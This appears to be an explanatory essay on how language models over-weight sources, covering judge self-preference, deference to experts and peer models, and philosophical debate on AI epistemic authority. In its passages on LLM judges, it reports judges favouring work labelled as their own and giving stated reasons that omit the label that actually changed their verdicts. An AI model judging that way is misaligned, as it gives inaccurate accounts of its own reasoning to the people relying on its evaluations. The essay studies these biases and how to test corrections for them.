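A developer should first repeat the label swap on new items, with the correction in place. The model's verdict should change less than before, or by the amount that the sources' reliability justifies. A model that always answers "not enough information" also passes a consistency test, so the developer should count abstentions separately.

The next step is to measure accuracy on items with known answers, including cases in which the judge's own answer is better and cases in which it is worse. With 100 of each, two corrections might give these invented results:

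| Judge | Picks its own better answer | Picks its own worse answer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 85 | 45 | 140 of 200 |
| Correction A | 80 | 25 | 155 of 200 |
| Correction B | 45 | 5 | 140 of 200 |

Correction B does more to stop the judge from choosing its own worse answers, but the judge now rejects most of its better ones and is no more accurate overall. It picks its own answer in 25% of comparisons when it should do so in 50%, so it is now biased against its own answers.

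The same test works for outside sources. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing each question with a verified update and with a plausible false one, then counting how often the model switches its answer in each case. A correction that reduces both counts equally may have made the model less likely to change its answers without making it better at telling good sources from bad.

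The developer should also vary the stated reliability of a source. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a wrong source 1.3% of the time when the source was labeled 20% reliable in the prompt, and 58.6% of the time when it was labeled 90% reliable. If a corrected model followed wrong sources at the same low rate under both labels, the correction would have removed its use of reliability along with the bias.

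A final test of a correction is to give the model advice from a source that is no better than chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a predictor's answer even when told in the prompt that the predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions. Some of the bias remains if a corrected model still moves towards such advice, and the correction has gone too far if the model moves away from it.

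## Judging whether the over-weighting is an appeal to authority

A model can give a source too much weight without appealing to its authority. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding names helps when titles sway the model but not when polished prose does. Most of the extra weight models give to AI-written text has causes other than authority. The best example of a fallacious appeal to a machine's authority comes from models tested in 2024, and newer models rarely make the same mistake.

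### Two conditions

An appeal to authority is fallacious when it meets two conditions, reliance and excess. Reliance means that the model accepts a claim because of the source's standing. Excess means that the model gives the claim more support than that standing warrants.

Swapping the source label shows whether a model relies on the source, because nothing else changes. Comparing the resulting shift with what the source's reliability justifies shows whether the model relies on it too much. In the antibiotic example, the names of the journal and the chatbot moved the model from 0.50 to 0.80, but their accuracy justified moving only to 0.69. The model relied on the names, and 0.11 of the shift was excess. A model that moved to exactly 0.69 would also have appealed to authority, but the appeal would have been sound.

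A label can change a model's verdict for reasons other than the authority it implies. For instance, changing the date on a text moved GPT-4o's choices more than changing its supposed author did. Labels that differ only in rank give better evidence of an appeal to authority. In tests by Mammen and colleagues, one model followed a physician far more often than a first-year medical student, probably because of the difference in rank.

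### Following a wrong expert

Bajaj and Tiganj found that nine wrong experts misled models on factual questions much more often than nine wrong friends did. Both groups gave the same answers, so the models were clearly relying on the experts' status, but it is harder to establish that they relied on it too much. If each expert is right 90% of the time and they err independently, their agreement should multiply the odds of their answer by about 390 million (9 to the ninth power). If all nine took the answer from one textbook, it should multiply the odds by only 9. Llama 3.3 70B multiplied them by about 2,900, which could be far too little or far too much, because the prompt didn't say how the experts had reached their answer.

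Following an expert who turns out to be wrong is an appeal to authority, but these results don't show that it was a fallacious one. A patient who follows a good doctor's rare mistake has still reasoned well.

If the prompt says a source is no more accurate than chance, any weight the model gives that source is too much. Gemma 3 12B often switched to the answer of an adviser described as right half the time on two-option questions. But the model may not have been relying on the adviser's authority, since any suggested answer might have swayed it the same way. If an unattributed answer had as strong an effect, the fault would be better described as suggestibility than as an appeal to authority.

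### Preferring AI writing without a label

When models chose GPT-4's product descriptions far more often than people did, nothing in the prompt identified the author, so the models had no stated credentials to rely on. But style can also suggest expertise, which the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) calls "plausibility of style" in *On trusting chatbots*. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn a subject's language along with its content. A model might likewise infer from expert-sounding prose that the author is an expert, and defer to that author.

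There is some evidence that models use style as a clue to the author's standing on medical questions, where an expert's title and an expert's way of writing seemed to act partly through the same feature inside a model. This is less likely to explain a preference between two descriptions of the same headphones. An experimenter could check by telling the model, truthfully or not, that the same pharmacist wrote both texts. If the model had used style as a clue to the author's standing, the preference should disappear. If the preference survives, the model is responding to the prose itself.

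On present evidence, "fluency shortcut" is a better name for the over-weighting than "appeal to authority". Models may recognise AI writing, but labelling a text as AI-generated usually lowers its score, so deference to a recognised AI author can't easily explain a higher score. The name fits search systems even more clearly, because a retriever that has learned to reward polish doesn't need to represent an author's reputation to score a text.

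The shortcut can still do as much harm as misplaced deference because, as Magnus points out, fluency is usually a sign of knowledge but isn't in chatbots.

### Favouring work labelled "your own"

Judges scored story material higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model". The label clearly caused the difference, but there are two possible explanations. The judge might treat itself as a good author, which would be an appeal to its own authority, or it might favour the work simply because it is labelled as its own, which is partiality.

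Partiality explains these results better than an appeal to authority does. Most of the judges also scored work lower than they had blind when the label credited another model. An appeal to the judge's own authority would explain higher scores for work labelled "your own", but not these lower ones, unless the judge also treated authorship by another model as a sign of poor work. The judges could read the work in both cases, so they had little need to infer its quality from who wrote it.

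Another test is to tell the judge how experts rated its earlier selections. Suppose the label "your own" adds 0.4 points. If the bonus disappears when the judge learns that experts usually ranked its selections last, the judge was relying on its own standing. If the bonus stays at 0.4, the judge is partial to its own selections.

Neither term applies to a judge that prefers its own answers without identifying their author. Familiar wording, a repeated mistake or the judge's own standards could produce that preference without any belief about the author.

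### Accepting a claim because another model made it

The clearest case that meets both conditions is the betting test by Bo and colleagues, in which small models from 2024 often backed an algorithm with a worse record than its human rival. The models showed no consistent preference between two algorithms, so the machine's standing mattered, and the record in the prompt showed that this standing didn't warrant the bet. The models may have made the mistake because they couldn't read the record properly, but that wouldn't make the bet any better supported.

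The evidence about other language models is weaker. Unanimous agreement among nine LLMs multiplied Llama's odds by about 40. Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was worth only 2.18 independent votes. If the nine LLMs were equally dependent on one another and each was correct about 84% of the time, the multiplier should be roughly 40. This estimate is rough because Kohli's judges did a different task, but it gives no reason to call Llama's response excessive.

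When models changed their answers, they also favoured an LLM's answer over a friend's. That may be sensible for factual questions. But the preference was stronger for moral questions, where there is less reason to think an LLM has better judgement, so this is the best candidate for undue deference. Without a measure of how often each adviser is right about moral questions, though, the result doesn't prove that the models deferred too much.

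Following the crowd is a different fault from appealing to authority. When repeated tables drew models away from a government source, the number of copies caused the shift. An experimenter can separate the two faults by changing the number of sources while keeping their authority fixed, and then doing the reverse.

Over-weighting is harder to classify in debates between copies of one model. The agents gave too much weight to an answer labelled as a peer's, since a copy is no more reliable than the agent reading it. But a peer is an equal, so "conformity" describes this error better than "deference to authority".

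### Whether a model can commit a fallacy

In the traditional sense, a fallacy is a defect in an argument, and a model that just answers "no" has given no argument. Its answer can be inaccurate without being fallacious, like the reading on a bathroom scale that is two kilos too high. Whether machines can make claims at all is also disputed. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) describe a standard view in epistemology that only humans can testify. They discuss "quasi-testimony" as a way to recognise that devices can assert things under some conditions without treating them as people.

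People often don't state their arguments either. A shopper who buys whatever a man in a white coat recommends may never put the reason into words, but we can still criticise the shopper's disposition to infer quality from a white coat. Schwitzgebel (2026) defends a view of belief that also focuses on dispositions. He argues that it makes fewer assumptions about how a mind is built than the view that beliefs are internal representations. Extending this approach from belief to inference in a language model is a further step, but it is useful because experiments can show how the model's answers vary with the evidence.

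A regular pattern should count as a disposition to infer only if it resembles the way a reasoner weighs testimony. A Gemma model showed such a pattern in one experiment. It rarely followed a wrong source described as 20% reliable, but usually followed one described as 90% reliable. By contrast, a model whose choices change because two passages swapped places has a position bias, and calling that a fallacy would not explain it any better.

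The objection is therefore right that a one-word answer contains no fallacy in the strict sense, although the answer may result from a disposition that would be fallacious if someone wrote it out as an argument. But when a model tells a user "the answer is B because a professor says so", it has given an argument, and the user can assess it like any other.

An appeal to authority is harder to identify when a label's influence is hidden. In tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, judges gave reasons such as clarity and completeness, but never mentioned the label that had changed some of their verdicts. Someone looking only for stated arguments would find no appeal to authority. Assessing dispositions works better, because swapping the labels reveals that they affect verdicts, though it doesn't show how.

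In Haverals and Martin's experiment, a strength could become a weakness when the labels changed, so the label seems to have altered how the judge assessed the text rather than serving as a separate reason for the verdict. Similarly, a diner may enjoy a wine more after seeing its price without arguing that expensive wines are good. This is usually called the halo effect. It is harder to challenge than an open appeal to authority because the reader never sees the premise they would need to question.

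### Can an AI system be an authority?

If no AI system could be an epistemic authority, every appeal to one would be unsound. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which makes authority relative to a person, a subject and a time. Roughly, an authority is in a much better position than that person to reach the truth on the subject, is able and prepared to help, and the person recognises it as such. On this definition, a medical AI system could be an authority for a patient without being one for a pharmacologist.

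The philosopher Rico Hauswald has made the best-known case for artificial authorities. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald starts from the opposing argument that an authority must know or understand more than a novice, which requires beliefs, and that language models arguably have none. Yet users deal with AI systems much as novices deal with experts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) lists the similarities as unequal knowledge, opacity and deference.

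Hauswald considers denying that models are authorities or granting that they have beliefs, but chooses instead to change the definition of authority. Under the new definition, deferring to a model means taking its output as a sign of the truth that is strong enough to justify adopting the belief it suggests. An output is a suitable sign only if such outputs are reliably related to what is true.

Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accuracy doesn't make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. They think a person who successfully incorporates an AI system into their work can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist using an image classifier might be an example. IBME's *New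 Publication*, a summary from a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, says an AI system on its own can hold only weak authority in certain contexts.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that we can regard AI as a potential source of authority without claiming that it is an expert. They also argue that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" can overlap.

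When deciding whether to accept a model's output, its reliability matters more than whether it counts as an "expert". Understanding still matters indirectly. A pharmacologist who knows why food interferes with an antibiotic can often tell when the usual advice doesn't apply. A system with an excellent record but without that kind of understanding may fail on unfamiliar cases, and its past accuracy does little to predict those failures.

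### The case for deferring and its limits

The track-record argument for deference is that following the more accurate party gives more correct answers. Suppose an AI system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and its user on 70, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 34 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. Always following the system gives 90 correct answers. If the user overrules it on a random quarter of their disagreements, the expected number falls to 85.

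Lange calls the strong version of this position AI preemptionism, because the system's answer replaces the user's own reasons. It works badly when the user has relevant information that the system lacks. Suppose the user has such information in five of the 34 disagreements and is right in four of them. Overruling the system only in those five gives 93 correct answers, three more than always deferring.

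Lange therefore proposes treating the system's output as one reason among others. A user would defer by default but stop or reconsider if the question lies outside the subject the system was tested on, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something the output probably doesn't account for. Deferring by default is closer to full deference than "one reason among others" suggests. But Lange thinks few current systems would meet the requirements for this default. Narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question unusual results.

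Some philosophers object that an AI system can't be held accountable. Mizrahi argues that a source that can't take responsibility for its outputs doesn't deserve the respect due to an authority. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) conclude that machine "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. The same problem arises on a larger scale in science. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) says philosophers widely hold that collaborative science depends on trust between accountable agents, yet many fields now use AI systems that nobody can fully understand.

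Accountability is evidence of reliability, since a doctor who could lose a licence has a strong reason to be careful. But once someone has measured a system's accuracy on the same kind of question, its lack of that incentive adds little evidence about whether its answer is true. Accountability still matters a great deal when a patient takes the wrong dose and needs someone to put it right.

Uneven reliability is a more serious problem. Magnus argues that one accuracy figure can't describe a chatbot, because its performance varies with the topic, the wording and the latest update. Checking it on familiar topics may not show how reliable it is on unfamiliar ones. ChatGPT once gave him good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science, but bad ones about a related thesis that only a handful of papers name. Obscure subjects are both unfamiliar to readers and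 rare in training data, so a chatbot's knowledge may end where the reader's does, which would be a coincidence with an ordinary source.

Magnus's stronger conclusion, that a chatbot couldn't be an authority at all, is less convincing. He argues that a chatbot models only discourse and has no concern for the truth, so everything it produces is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. He was writing about chatbots from 2022 to 2024. In one of his examples, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that made-up court cases were in legal databases, although it had no access to any. Current systems can search databases and run programs. More importantly, a source can be reliable without caring about the truth, as a thermometer is. Hauswald makes this point in the title of his reply to Mizrahi, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective).

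Deference is also harder to justify when the grounds for an answer are unclear. Lange notes that a human expert who hesitates or contradicts an accepted method gives others a reason for doubt, while an AI system may give no such sign. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis also can't tell when it doesn't fit the patient. A written explanation helps only if it reflects what produced the answer, and it may not, as the judges that never mentioned their labels show. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests a modest standard, under which a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and can't do.

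### Rejecting a claim because an AI made it

The opposite error is to discount a sound claim because it came from an AI system. The same two conditions apply in reverse, in that the discount rests on the source's low standing and that standing doesn't justify it. The models may have made this error when they chose GPT-4's literary texts about half the time with authorship hidden but only 30% of the time with true labels, since they had the texts in front of them and the task was to judge style.

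Discounting a claim can be reasonable before anyone has examined it. Schwitzgebel argues, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), that authorship is "evidence about evidence". He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time, and knowing that an expert worked out an argument and chose its words gives them a reason to take it seriously. He thinks this holds even if an AI system could have produced exactly the same text.

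One reader of Daily Nous said they used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth the effort, but had no such confidence in a difficult passage from Claude. That doubt is a good reason to spend less time on the passage, but not a good reason to call it false.

Better evidence of a paper's quality can make authorship less important. The philosopher Dale Miller commented that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that whether a human wrote the paper matters much less. Another commenter replied that published papers vary widely, so knowing who wrote one still helps in judging it. Both can be right, because knowing the author is less useful when review catches most errors, but it still helps.

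Another reader, Matthew Braham, asked in July 2026 whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading if an AI system found it. Mathematics is a difficult case for anyone who rejects claims because of where they come from, since a proof can be checked without trusting its author.

### When checking replaces deference

In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had guided theoretical computer science since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It says that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*,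 explains that the new algorithm has a running time of

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of conditions. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c.

OpenAI released the result with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The checker applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. As an invented example, suppose a reader initially gives an AI proof a 20% chance of being right and a professor's proof an 80% chance. Suppose also that the check passes every right proof and one wrong proof in 10,000. After a successful check, the odds of being right are 2,500 to 1 for the AI proof and 40,000 to 1 for the professor's. The reader should accept both, and the initial difference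 in trust hardly matters.

Relying on a formal check still means trusting that the formal statement means what people think it means and that the checking program works. Someone has to confirm both. Fortnow notes that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but a reader who wants the stronger one needs the argument in the paper.

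Fortnow had not verified the proof himself when he called the hypothesis "toast". He relied on others, but he had much better grounds than OpenAI's reputation. Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. People who rework an argument are more likely to succeed if it is right than if it is wrong, so their agreement adds evidence in the way Goldman required.

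A checked proof may also leave its readers without much understanding. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside effort to understand and verify the result. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis that the result refuted. OpenAI did not pay them or require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before the public release.

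The refutation also removes the support for many results that assumed the hypothesis, but Fortnow points out that those results may still be true. Likewise, showing that a model accepted an answer through a bad appeal to authority removes one reason to believe the answer, but someone still has to check whether it is right.

Most questions can't be settled by a proof checker like Lean. Nobody can prove from definitions that an antibiotic works better on an empty stomach. A reader can still check some of the claim instead of deferring, by opening the cited trial, seeing whether it tested that drug, and repeating the calculation. Whether to trust the rest depends on how reliable the people who ran the trial are.

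### Citing a chatbot to win an argument

People now appeal to AI systems in disputes. Henderson's *There is no oracle* describes users of the social network X asking "Grok, is this true?" to fact-check their opponents. In a March 2025 post on the ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann describes a language expert on Danish radio who didn't know the answer to a listener's question, so he read out ChatGPT's answer and called it plausible. Seemann thought the question probably had no known answer.

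He accepts that people often have to cite authorities, since nobody can repeat all of science personally. He objects to quoting a chatbot because the person quoting it controls what everyone else sees. That person may have asked a leading question, cropped earlier instructions out of the screenshot, or repeated the question until they got an answer that suited them.

A chatbot's answer can be much weaker evidence if someone asked repeatedly and showed only the answer they wanted. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and each attempt is independent. A "yes" from a single attempt multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If someone asks up to six times and shares a screenshot of only a "yes", the chance of getting at least one is nearly 100% when the claim is true and 74% when it is false, so the screenshot multiplies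 the odds by only about 1.4. An opponent who doesn't know how many attempts there were can't tell which figure applies.

The audience may also defer too readily. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* describes an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that showing a chatbot's step-by-step reasoning encourages people to see the chatbot as intellectually superior and defer to it.

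Someone who wants to cite a chatbot fairly can share the full conversation, name the model, and take responsibility for checking its sources. In a dispute about the antibiotic, this would usually mean citing the journal article instead. Seemann warns that a disclaimer such as "of course, it's just an AI, but..." doesn't solve the problem, because the discussion still starts from the chatbot's answer. An opponent who dismisses the answer merely because a chatbot gave it makes the opposite mistake, also without looking at the evidence.
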